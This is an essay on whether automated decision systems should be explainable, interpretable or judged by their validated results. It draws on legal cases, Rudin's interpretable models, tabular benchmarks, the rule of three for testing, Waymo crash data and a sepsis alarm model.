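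The Houston case supports requiring that people be able to check a score, which is different from requiring that someone be able to explain it. For this claim, the judge took "accuracy" to mean only that the vendor had calculated the score correctly by its own method and with the right data. If the district had used a neural network and given each teacher's expert the code and all the data, the expert could have recalculated the teacher's score. That would probably have satisfied the judge, even if nobody understood why the network rated her as it did. A clear explanation would not have satisfied him if she had no way to check it. The ruling also concerns a public employer, and the Fourteenth Amendment doesn't bind private banks or hospitals.

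Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues more generally that people need evidence to challenge a decision, and that an explanation alone leaves them unable to verify it. Vredenburgh replies to this kind of view with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for and got none of them. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination against people with bipolar disorder and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family and wouldn't know that a "red" score was worth complaining about. They need the employer's reasons for using the test before the evidence means much to them. I see no conflict between the two views in practice, since a teacher in Houston would have needed both the evidence and an explanation.

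### Institutions that can't say why they acted

The Dutch tax authorities used a learning algorithm to help assess claims for childcare benefits, and it disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. The authorities wrongly accused many families, some of whom went bankrupt, and thousands of children ended up in foster care. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada report in *Reclaiming transparency* (2022) that officials told people who challenged the system that they couldn't access the algorithm's inputs. Some officials reportedly defended decisions "because the algorithm said so".

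The accountability argument generalises from such cases. An institution should answer for what it does to people. If its staff can't say why it acted, they can blame the machine, and the machine's supplier can blame the way they used it. A system that nobody can explain therefore lets those with power avoid responsibility. The Netherlands Court of Auditors found something close to this in ministries that had outsourced their algorithms. The ministries knew little about the algorithms, and in some cases the minister referred the auditors to the supplier.

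But Busuioc and colleagues want institutions to disclose the system itself rather than explain it, so that journalists, researchers and courts can investigate it and raise the alarm. They worry that explanations make the problem worse, because the supplier usually produces them and can choose what to reveal. They compare this with the European Central Bank, which resisted releasing raw information and preferred to explain its reasoning in its own words. If a public body can't secure disclosure, they think it should seriously consider whether a high-stakes use is justified. Their condition of use, like the Houston court's, is mostly about access.

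A simpler rule would also stop institutions from shifting blame. An article on Verfassungsblog proposes that public agencies should keep giving the same kind of reasons they give for human decisions, and should stay fully responsible however they reached the decision. An agency could not then defend a decision by saying that an algorithm made it. This weakens the accountability argument considerably, because the law can assign responsibility without anyone understanding the model. But the rule would not reveal what went wrong, and an agency that has to compensate thousands of families still needs to find out why its system flagged them if it wants to keep using it.

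### Not knowing when a system will stop working

The safety argument is that tests only show how well a system works in the conditions tested, and conditions in use can differ. If people know what the system relies on, they can predict which differences will matter. Otherwise, they may not discover a problem until a patient is injured.

The classifier that labelled a husky a wolf because of the snow would pass a test in which every wolf also stood on snow. Only someone who knew that it relied on snow could predict that it would miss a wolf on grass. The same problem is more serious in medicine. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to check whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, she may rely on the diagnosis for the wrong reasons. A medically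 plausible justification would not help her, because she needs to know what evidence the model actually used.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed and killed 189 people. The aircraft's stability software depended heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor malfunctioned, the software pushed the nose down. An engineer who wants to prevent the next crash needs to know about this dependence on a single sensor. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was going up is true in a sense, but it leaves out the sensor.

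The example supports the safety argument less than it first appears to. The software was not a neural network, and engineers could have found its dependence on one sensor by examining the design before the crash. They could also have found the fault without examining the design, by feeding the software a false reading in a simulator. Knowing the design would have helped mainly by telling them which test to run. The strength of the safety argument therefore depends on how many dangerous failures testers would miss without such knowledge.

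### Whether people are any more transparent

Zerilli and colleagues think that demands for explainable AI often involve a double standard. Nobody can inspect the brain processes behind a judge's sentence or a doctor's hunch. People are often wrong about their own motives and invent respectable ones afterwards. A judge may decide what outcome is fair and then search for a precedent that can be made to support it. Research suggests that prejudicial publicity affects judges about as much as it affects jurors, and appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible. Yet society lets judges decide and asks only that they give reasons.

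These reasons explain behaviour through beliefs and desires, an approach the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. Saying that Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house explains her evening better than a catalogue of her neurons would. Zerilli and colleagues want the same level of explanation from machines. For example, a car insurer could tell a driver which factors raised her premium, or that she would have qualified for the cheapest tier if she had driven less at night. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but object to rules that require access to a model's "innards" when no human could meet the equivalent standard. They think the amount of transparency required should depend on the stakes, whether a human or a machine makes the decision.

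Günther and Kasirzadeh give two arguments for holding machines to a stricter standard. The first is that people design algorithms and can change them, whereas they can't easily change how a colleague's brain works, and this control makes them more responsible for what an algorithm does. The second is that examining an algorithm's design is often feasible, and both sides agree that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably practical.

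Their other argument is that some systems don't meet even the human standard. Consider a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures and relies on a feature such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each x is the colour of a pixel. No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this feature, so there may be nothing to report as the network's reason. A second program might offer an approximate reason in plain language, but nobody could verify that it was faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such systems "proper black boxes" and think that people have to fall back on explaining their design.

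That fallback would be of little use to a person who wants to know why she lost her benefits, because a description of the network's layers doesn't tell her the reason. I think the argument itself provides a stronger objection to Zerilli and colleagues' position. If machines only have to meet the standard we set for human officials, which is to give reasons, then a machine fails that standard when nobody can give true reasons for its decisions.

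Zerilli and colleagues could answer that the official's stated reasons may also be false. But an appeal court can overturn a decision because the stated reasons are bad, whatever the judge's real reasons were, and a judge who has announced a rule is under some pressure to follow it next time. By contrast, if a bank writes a good justification for a refusal that its model reached on other grounds, the model will keep using those other grounds for the next applicant.

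### Which arguments need reasons and which need causes

A right to justifying reasons entitles a person to know what rule an institution applied, why the rule is a good one and why it applies to her case. A right to internal causes would entitle her to know what inside the model produced the output. Someone can have one kind of explanation without the other. An engineer might trace a refusal to a pattern of activations without knowing whether the refusal was fair. A compliance officer might write a persuasive defence of a decision without knowing how the model reached it.

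Vredenburgh's moral argument requires reasons that justify a decision, along with some assurance that the model really follows the rule in question. The double-standard objection doesn't defeat it, because the argument also applies to human institutions, such as the court that tries Josef K. in Kafka's The Trial. If nobody can state a reasonably accurate rule for how a model decides, an institution shouldn't use it to impose penalties or withhold entitlements, because people can't plan around it.

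The legal argument also holds. The precedent behind the Houston ruling concerned an ordinary drug test, so the judge was applying an old standard to a new kind of evidence. That standard requires that people learn the grounds for a decision in enough detail to show an error, and that they have the means to check those grounds. Neither requirement involves explaining what inside the model caused the decision, but a model that outsiders can't obtain or rerun would not meet the standard.

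Only part of the accountability argument remains. A human official who relies on a hunch can also avoid responsibility, and the remedy in both cases is to make the institution give reasons and bear the consequences. Internal causes matter afterwards, when somebody has to repair the system.

The safety argument is the only one that depends mainly on the internal causes of a model's behavior, and the double-standard objection is most effective against it. Patients judge surgeons by their training and record, without knowing how their brains work. Günther and Kasirzadeh have a good reply, which is that engineers can look inside a model and fix what they find. But they present this as a default that other considerations might override, such as the chance of a breakthrough with a powerful but opaque system. Their reply supports a duty to investigate a model as far as is feasible. Banning an opaque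 model would need the further premise that tests would miss its dangerous failures, and a hospital could reasonably ask for evidence of this before giving up an accurate scan reader. But a welfare office that wants to cut someone's benefits must be able to tell her what rule she broke, however accurate its model is.

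## The case for allowing only models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that organisations should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes roles and replace them with inherently interpretable ones, which people can read. She rejects the assumption that these models would be less accurate, which a hospital makes when it hesitates to give up an accurate scan reader. When *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019, Rudin had worked on models for healthcare, criminal justice, lending and power grids, and had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a fully opaque model.

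Rudin's main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they don't fully match the model they explain. If one did, people could use it in place of the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the reader can't tell which. With a readable model, people read the model that makes the decision, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong.

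Complicated models also invite mistakes by the people who use them. COMPAS, the secret reoffending score, needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, the chance of at least one error in a defendant's file is

1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

Rudin compares COMPAS with a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in data from Broward County, Florida. The list predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if they are a man aged 18 to 20, are aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or have more than three prior offences. It needs only age, sex and criminal record, so the same clerks would make an error in about 3% of files. Rudin reports that the list and COMPAS were about equally accurate on that data.

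### Two proposals for lawmakers

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. Companies that sold an opaque model anyway could be held to account, much as they are for false advertising. The weaker proposal would allow opaque models but make organisations report how accurate readable methods are at the same task.

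The stronger proposal depends on who has to look for the readable model. Rudin puts the burden on the companies that sell opaque ones, but points out that these companies profit from secrecy, so they have little reason to look hard. Even a willing company may fail, because building a good readable model takes expertise that many organisations lack. The weaker proposal has a similar problem, since a bank could build a poor readable model and report its results. Rudin expects the fear of criticism to prevent this, but critics would need access to the bank's data to show they could do better.

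A supervisor has that access. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that financial regulators could require developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one by showing how much better it performs in various scenarios. This is close to Rudin's weaker proposal, with the advantage that the supervisor can examine the simpler model and tell the bank to try again.

### A scoring rule for the loan applicant

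One common kind of readable model is the points-based scorecard, and doctors use hundreds of them. Here is an invented one for our loan applicant, in the format of a reoffending score that Rudin reproduces:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Debts above half of yearly income | +2 |
| Two or more missed payments in the past year | +2 |
| Income of £45,000 or more | −1 |
| Five years or more with the same employer | −1 |

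The bank turns the total into a risk of default with the formula

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(5 − points))

and lends to anyone with 3 points or fewer. Our applicant has high debts and two missed payments, earns £30,000 and started her job two years ago. She gets 4 points, which means a risk of 26.9%, and the bank refuses her. With an income of £45,000 she would have had 3 points, a risk of 11.9%, and the loan. If one of the missed payments turns out to be the bank's own mistake, she drops to 2 points and a risk of 4.7%.

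She can work all this out with a pencil. She can also see that her place of birth isn't on the list, although she might object that rewarding long service with one employer favours people who have lived in the country for years. If she shows the loan officer a signed contract for a job that pays £46,000, he knows exactly how much it should count. Judges using COMPAS have to guess at such adjustments. According to Rudin, the score ignores how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this.

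An algorithm chooses the items and points from past cases. For rule lists and decision trees, Rudin describes a search for the model that minimises

share of past cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be worth including. Finding the best model is a hard computational problem in general, but CORELS solved it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

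### What the pneumonia models had learned

In the 1990s, researchers in the United States trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and co-authors retold the story in 2015. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data contained the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

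The rule was true of the data because doctors knew that pneumonia was especially dangerous for people with asthma and sent these patients straight to intensive care. The extra care brought their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients with asthma would have lost the care that kept them alive. The researchers decided against using the neural network, which had probably learned the same pattern. They were more worried about other patterns that nobody had spotted.

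An accuracy test on the same data would have missed the problem. In such a test, researchers hold back some of the patients' records and compare the model's predictions with what happened to those patients. But the same hospitals had treated those patients in the same way as the rest. Suppose that 5% of the patients with asthma died and 11% of the others did. A model that gave asthma patients a 5% risk would score better than one that gave them the high risk they would face at home, so the dangerous pattern would improve the model's score. For a test to expose the pattern, the researchers would have had to send asthma patients home and record how many died.

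Caruana and co-authors then trained a generalised additive model on pneumonia data, with added terms for pairs of inputs. It learned the asthma pattern too, but as a separate term that doctors could see and correct. It was about as accurate as the best opaque models the team tried.

As with the Boeing sensor, testers could have found the pattern in the neural network from outside by changing "asthma" from no to yes in patients' records, but only if they already suspected asthma. With a readable model, people can see all the patterns without knowing what to look for. But they still have to judge which ones are dangerous, and a reader without medical knowledge could easily have mistaken the asthma rule for a discovery.

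This is a clear case of a dangerous failure that tests miss, and the hospital could reasonably ask to see such a case before giving up its scan reader. Similar failures are likely wherever past decisions shaped the data. A bank, for example, only has repayment records for people it lent to.

### Why an accurate readable model might exist

Rudin has a technical argument for expecting readable models to be accurate in many fields. For any set of data, consider every possible model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

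error of the model ≤ lowest error + ε

where ε is a small tolerance. Researchers call this collection the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Data are finite, so they often can't settle which of many different models is best, and the set is large. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin suspects that this happens often, because very different algorithms tend to perform about equally well on the same data. The argument makes an accurate readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one for a particular problem, and someone still has to find it.

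The same fact means that equally accurate models can disagree about individuals, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If two models are each right about 90% of applicants but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 20% of applicants. One model might approve our applicant's loan and the other refuse it, and the bank couldn't use accuracy to choose between them. A readable model shows her the real reason it refused her, but not why the bank chose it over an equally good model that would have accepted her. Opaque models have this problem too, but a bank that switches to a readable model for fairness should expect to change the outcome for some people.

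### What readability costs on tables of data

Older evidence mostly supports Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build an opaque model and explain it. Rudin's team entered an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well.

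Recent comparisons usually measure accuracy by AUC. For loans, this is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random borrower who defaulted than to a random borrower who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared six methods on 24 real datasets from credit, health, marketing and pricing. Among these methods, LightGBM and XGBoost combine many decision trees and are opaque. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a modern additive model, and RuleFit produces a list of weighted rules.

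| Model | Average AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 |

LightGBM would put about one more pair of borrowers per thousand in the right order than the EBM, and about nine more than RuleFit. Krishnamoorthy's two rule-based methods did about as well as RuleFit. On three small medical datasets, the better of the two beat every other model by 0.005 to 0.01.

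Readable models do less well on TabArena, a larger benchmark. It has 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 to represent real-world tables, according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), and it ranks methods by Elo, the rating system from chess. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the full rankings for autumn 2026, which include its own model. A tuned EBM is rated 1,254, compared with 1,400 for CatBoost (another tree-based method) and 988 for a tuned linear model. At those ratings, CatBoost should beat the EBM in about 70% of their head-to-head comparisons.

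Elo counts wins regardless of margin, so a model that is always slightly better ends up far ahead. TabArena also reports the average share of a method's error that the best method on each dataset would have removed. This share was 21% for the EBM, 17% for CatBoost and 34% for the linear model. In the original *TabArena* (2025) results, the EBM's figure was 14%. The best opaque models have improved a lot since then, while the EBM probably hasn't got worse.

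Most of the new leaders are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A bank then gives the network its past loans and the new application, and gets a prediction without training its own model. The top model in Cheng and colleagues' table, Kumo-Tabular, has a rating of 1,957, so it should beat the EBM about 98% of the time.

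In lending, the gains so far look smaller. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. The foundation model TabPFN-3 had the highest average AUC, 0.764, and the best conventional method, CatBoost, had 0.750. The study did not include an EBM or any other additive model, so it does not show how well the best readable models would have done.

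It does show that a very simple model can be worse at ranking loans by risk. On six of the datasets, with the default rate set at 15%, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.716, against 0.770 for CatBoost and 0.783 for TabPFN-3. For every thousand pairs of a loan that defaulted and one that didn't, logistic regression put 67 more in the wrong order than TabPFN-3 did, a difference a bank would notice. But when Baesens and colleagues cut defaults to 0.25% of loans, logistic regression slightly outperformed CatBoost. It also best predicted the overall default rate, missing by less than 0.1 percentage points on average across the 14 datasets, whereas TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults in every one.

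Financial supervisors disagree about the trade-off between explainability and performance. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite two reports from 2023. In one, the European Banking Authority highlights the trade-off. In the other, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions and the Global Risk Institute say that complex models may not always predict better than interpretable ones. Krishnamoorthy's results for additive models fit the Canadian view, while the results for logistic regression fit the European one. Because foundation models have progressed, the European view now fits additive models better than it did in 2023.

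Rudin would add that benchmarks measure the wrong thing because they use fixed data, whereas in practice people can read a model, notice a problem and fix the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm made a difference of at most 1%, and the team gained far more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. The pneumonia case supports this point, since the asthma pattern would have raised a model's benchmark score. Part of opaque models' lead on benchmarks may come from patterns that a careful reader would remove, but the benchmarks can't show how much.

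Lawmakers who adopted the stronger proposal would therefore have to define "the same level of performance." With a tolerance of 0.005 in AUC, the EBM would count as equal to LightGBM in Krishnamoorthy's comparison, but RuleFit would not. With no tolerance, every improvement in opaque models would allow more of them to be used, however little the improvement mattered to borrowers or patients.

Opaque models may also help build readable ones. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in one step. People can read the curves that score an applicant, even though they can't follow how the network arrived at them.

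### Images and language

All these comparisons use tables in which each column records something meaningful, such as income or age. A single pixel, or a single moment in a sound recording, means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless even if it were accurate.

For images, Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a picture with examples from the training data. One might identify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat look like those of sparrows it has seen. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, says there is no reason to think that an interpretable robotic surgeon would be worse than an opaque one. But these image networks also learn what counts as similar, so a radiologist could see that one had matched a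 shadow on a scan to an earlier tumour without knowing whether it did so because of the shape or because the same machine took both pictures.

Language is harder still for readable models. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) points out that a decision tree can't replace a large language model, and proposes confining the language model to tasks around the decision. Suppose someone applies for a benefit by letter. A language model reads the letter and fills in facts such as employment, income and residence. A Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how these facts affect each other's probabilities, then works out whether the person is eligible. Experts design the network in advance, and anyone can inspect it. If the facts don't fit together, the network prompts the language model to reread the letter. Finally, a language model puts the result into words.

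Leonelli presents this as a concept and considers extracting facts from the letter an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads "I stopped working in May" as "employed", the network will reason correctly from a false fact. The applicant could at least see the false fact and correct it, which most opaque systems don't allow. But the approach suits only decisions that depend on a short list of facts, and the language model itself remains opaque.

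### When a readable model is too big to read

In Krishnamoorthy's comparison, the EBM has more parts to inspect than XGBoost, which is opaque. The count slightly overstates the EBM's complexity, since most of its parts are points on curves that people can take in at a glance. But a supervisor checking the whole model has to study every curve and every table of paired inputs, and could easily miss something. Shorter models are also more complex than they look. Krishnamoorthy estimates that a RuleFit rule typically combines three or four conditions, so 133 rules may contain about 400 conditions.

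A model's inputs matter as much as its form. For datasets with more than 99 variables, Baesens and colleagues combined the variables into at most 99 mathematical mixtures. A logistic regression on these mixtures is simple, but telling our applicant that she scored badly on mixture 17 would not help her. Even a small model with clear inputs doesn't guarantee good oversight. In one experiment, people who could see how a simple model worked were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

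A legal duty to use readable models therefore needs a test of whether people can read them. A regulator could give a bank's loan officers the model and a few applicants' files, and ask them to work out each score and say what would change it. Our applicant's four-line table would pass, but a decision tree with four hundred branches probably would not.

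## The case for judging systems by their results

A regulator could also consider only whether a model gives the right answers, without requiring that anyone understand how it works. A hospital could then rely on a scan-reading model that it had tested on enough patients, even if nobody knew why the model marked one shadow as a tumour and ignored another.

### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

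Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and the mechanism is still uncertain. In 2019, the ethicist Alex John London used these examples to argue that people shouldn't demand more understanding from medical AI than medicine itself can offer. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

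1. Doctors are right to use a treatment that careful trials support, even if nobody can explain how it works.
2. Where people know little about causes, trial results are more trustworthy than explanations.
3. Researchers can test an opaque AI system on a specific task, much as they test a drug for a specific illness.
4. So doctors can rely on an opaque system for the tasks on which it has passed such tests.

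The first premise is hard to deny, although the examples of aspirin and lithium make it look stronger than it is. Regulators know a lot about most new drugs before the main trials start, including their ingredients and which doses are toxic to animals.

London has good evidence for the second premise. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with very extensive operations because, in theory, removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials showed that the theory was false. Drug developers also start from theories about how a drug should act, but about nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London concludes that hospitals put patients at risk if they choose a less accurate model merely because it is simpler.

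The third premise seems to conflict with the pneumonia models, which scored well in tests and would have sent patients with asthma home. London replies that the models accurately predicted who would die under the hospitals' usual care, but that nobody had tested them on deciding who could safely go home. London would restrict each system to the decisions on which it has passed tests, just as a drug's label lists the illnesses it treats.

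This answer is reasonable, but it makes validation much more demanding. Someone has to notice that the data don't measure what the hospital needs to know, as the pneumonia researchers did with the help of a readable model. The hospital then needs a trial that measures what happens to patients when doctors act on the system's advice. London wants such trials before a system enters clinical use.

### Belief without understanding

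Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma gave the argument a more general form in 2021. Under their view, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a system's output if the process behind it gives correct results most of the time. They can judge this from four kinds of evidence:

- verification and validation, meaning checks that the software does what its designers specified and that its output matches reality
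- robustness analysis, which tests whether the results survive changes in the inputs or assumptions
- the history of the system's successes and failures in use
- the knowledge of experts in the field.

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations can replace this evidence. If a second program explains the scan reader, doctors need a reason to trust the second program too. Durán and Jongsma also accept that reliability doesn't settle what a doctor should do. A system might reliably predict that an operation would add a year to a patient's life, and the patient might still not want the operation.

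Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) goes further and disputes that there is an important black box problem at all. Krishnan thinks that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, and that people should instead work directly on the problems that make them ask for it. If a bank's supervisor worries that a scoring model discriminates against people born abroad, the supervisor can change the place of birth in thousands of files and see whether the scores move. This test works well for the supervisor, but our loan applicant can't run it because she has only her own file and no access to the model.

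The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on the kind of system that makes it. Nobody needs to know why a program sorted a parcel into the wrong van, but a person sent to prison is owed reasons whether a judge or a machine made the decision. Robbins also argued that people can check an explanation only if they already know which considerations are acceptable, and that if they know this, they could write the rules themselves without machine learning. This second argument seems too strong for lending. A bank may know that it can use income and debts but not place of birth, and still need data to find out how much weight to give income and debts.

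Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025), in *Beyond Explainability*, turn the argument into a policy that makes validation the central duty. They classify systems by whether they are valid and whether people can explain them:

| | Explainable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The ideal, but often limited to simple models or low stakes | Usable in important roles, with rules on accountability and liability |
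| Not valid | Fit for supervised trials with lighter rules | Needs audits and stress tests, and sometimes a ban |

Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel would require validation before and after release, with independent bodies evaluating high-risk systems and public money for test data so that small firms can take part. They also warn against using validation as an excuse for opacity, and would make developers invest in explanation where the cost is reasonable. They cite the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk as one example of an existing duty to validate, but the guidance that replaced it in 2026 is not enforceable.

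Their idea of validation includes fairness and legal compliance as well as accuracy. A test can count how many people of each nationality a bank refuses, but somebody still has to decide which differences are unfair.

### How a model differs from a drug

A drug trial is useful only if patients later get the drug that researchers tested. A lithium tablet made this year has the same active ingredient as one made in 1975, but a developer can change a model overnight. An update may raise average accuracy and still make the model worse for some patients. If every update needed a new trial, hospitals would often have to use outdated software. US law therefore lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approve a plan for future changes in advance. The manufacturer states what it will change and how it will test each change, and can then make those changes without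 applying again.

The conditions a model works in can change even if the model doesn't. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the AI that reads its scans starts getting images unlike those in its trial. Drugs have a similar problem, because patients in ordinary clinics often have other illnesses that would have kept them out of a trial. The problem is milder for drugs because new equipment such as a scanner doesn't change how they work.

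The most important difference between drugs and neural networks is that drugs act on human biology. Results from a few thousand volunteers carry over to millions of patients because human bodies work in broadly similar ways and change very slowly, so doctors can rely on those results even when they don't understand how a drug works. With neural networks, however, London acknowledges that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can alter which features the network relies on. Ten thousand correct readings are therefore good evidence about the next scan only if that scan resembles the ones in the test.

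AI has one advantage over drugs in testing. Researchers can run a model on a million stored scans without risk to anyone, and can rerun it on a scan with one detail changed. This makes the third premise true for tasks where the correct answers are already recorded and conditions are stable. For other tasks, a hospital has to keep testing the system for as long as it uses it.

### How many tests it takes

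Suppose that a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that a failure on one occasion doesn't affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If testers see no failures, they can reject any value of p that would have given a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

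Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, testers need about three million trials without a failure.

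| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed with no failures | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Under a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 8 years |

A system also has to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, it would have to fail only about once in 28 million uses. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need more trials, because the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7.

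Validation is practical for errors that are fairly common and each tolerable, such as a mistaken credit score. It is much less practical for rare disasters, unless computers can run the trials and check the results.

The rule also depends on assumptions that AI systems often break. The trials must be independent, but three million scans from two hospitals may share machines and labelling habits. The trials must also represent real use, and the system must not change partway through. Finally, testers must be able to recognise a failure. If the bank unfairly refused our applicant, the refusal would not appear in its records as an error, because she never got a loan to repay.

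### Driverless cars

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet was no worse would take

3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

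without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove the safety of their cars by test driving alone before selling them.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has now driven almost exactly that far. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports the company's figures for 271 million driverless miles in five US cities up to the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The second figure is a difference of 841 crashes, which implies that Waymo had about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. With that many crashes, chance is not a plausible explanation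 for the gap.

The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, crashes involving human drivers would have killed only about three people over the same distance. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was not to blame, but the human figure counts deaths regardless of blame. If this crash counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

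An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made the comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Companies must report even trivial crashes of automated cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't call the police. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash. Only 22% of the crashes met or possibly met that standard. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

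The results varied a lot between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was lower than human drivers' by 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but by only 35% in San Francisco. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the study, reports that the rate in Austin was slightly higher than human drivers', which IIHS attributed to the small number of miles driven there. It also reports that half of Waymo's crashes, but only 8% of human drivers', happened on streets with very low speed limits, and that the cars didn't use motorways. The average is therefore weak evidence of how safe the cars would be in Austin or on a motorway.

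Empty cars make injury figures harder to interpret. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California were driven without a passenger, and an empty car has no occupants who could be injured. Some insurers also want more evidence before they treat driverless miles differently. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that a US insurers' association is asking for data on the causes of crashes and the cost of repairs.

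Waymo is the best example of judging a system by its results. A crash is easy to recognise, the law requires the company to report it, and Waymo's record can be compared with that of human drivers. Nobody had to explain the cars' neural networks to produce this evidence. But most of it came after the cars had started carrying passengers, and Waymo changed its software during that time. No single version of the software has driven close to the full 271 million miles, so Waymo's mileage is a record of how well the company manages its cars.

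### A sepsis alarm that failed outside testing

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat sepsis early. Epic, which sells electronic records systems to many US hospitals, also supplied them with a model that warned of sepsis. The company reported that the model had an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Andrew Wong and co-authors tested the model in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63.

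At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged patients in 18% of hospital stays. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis. The model also missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis (1,709 of 2,552).

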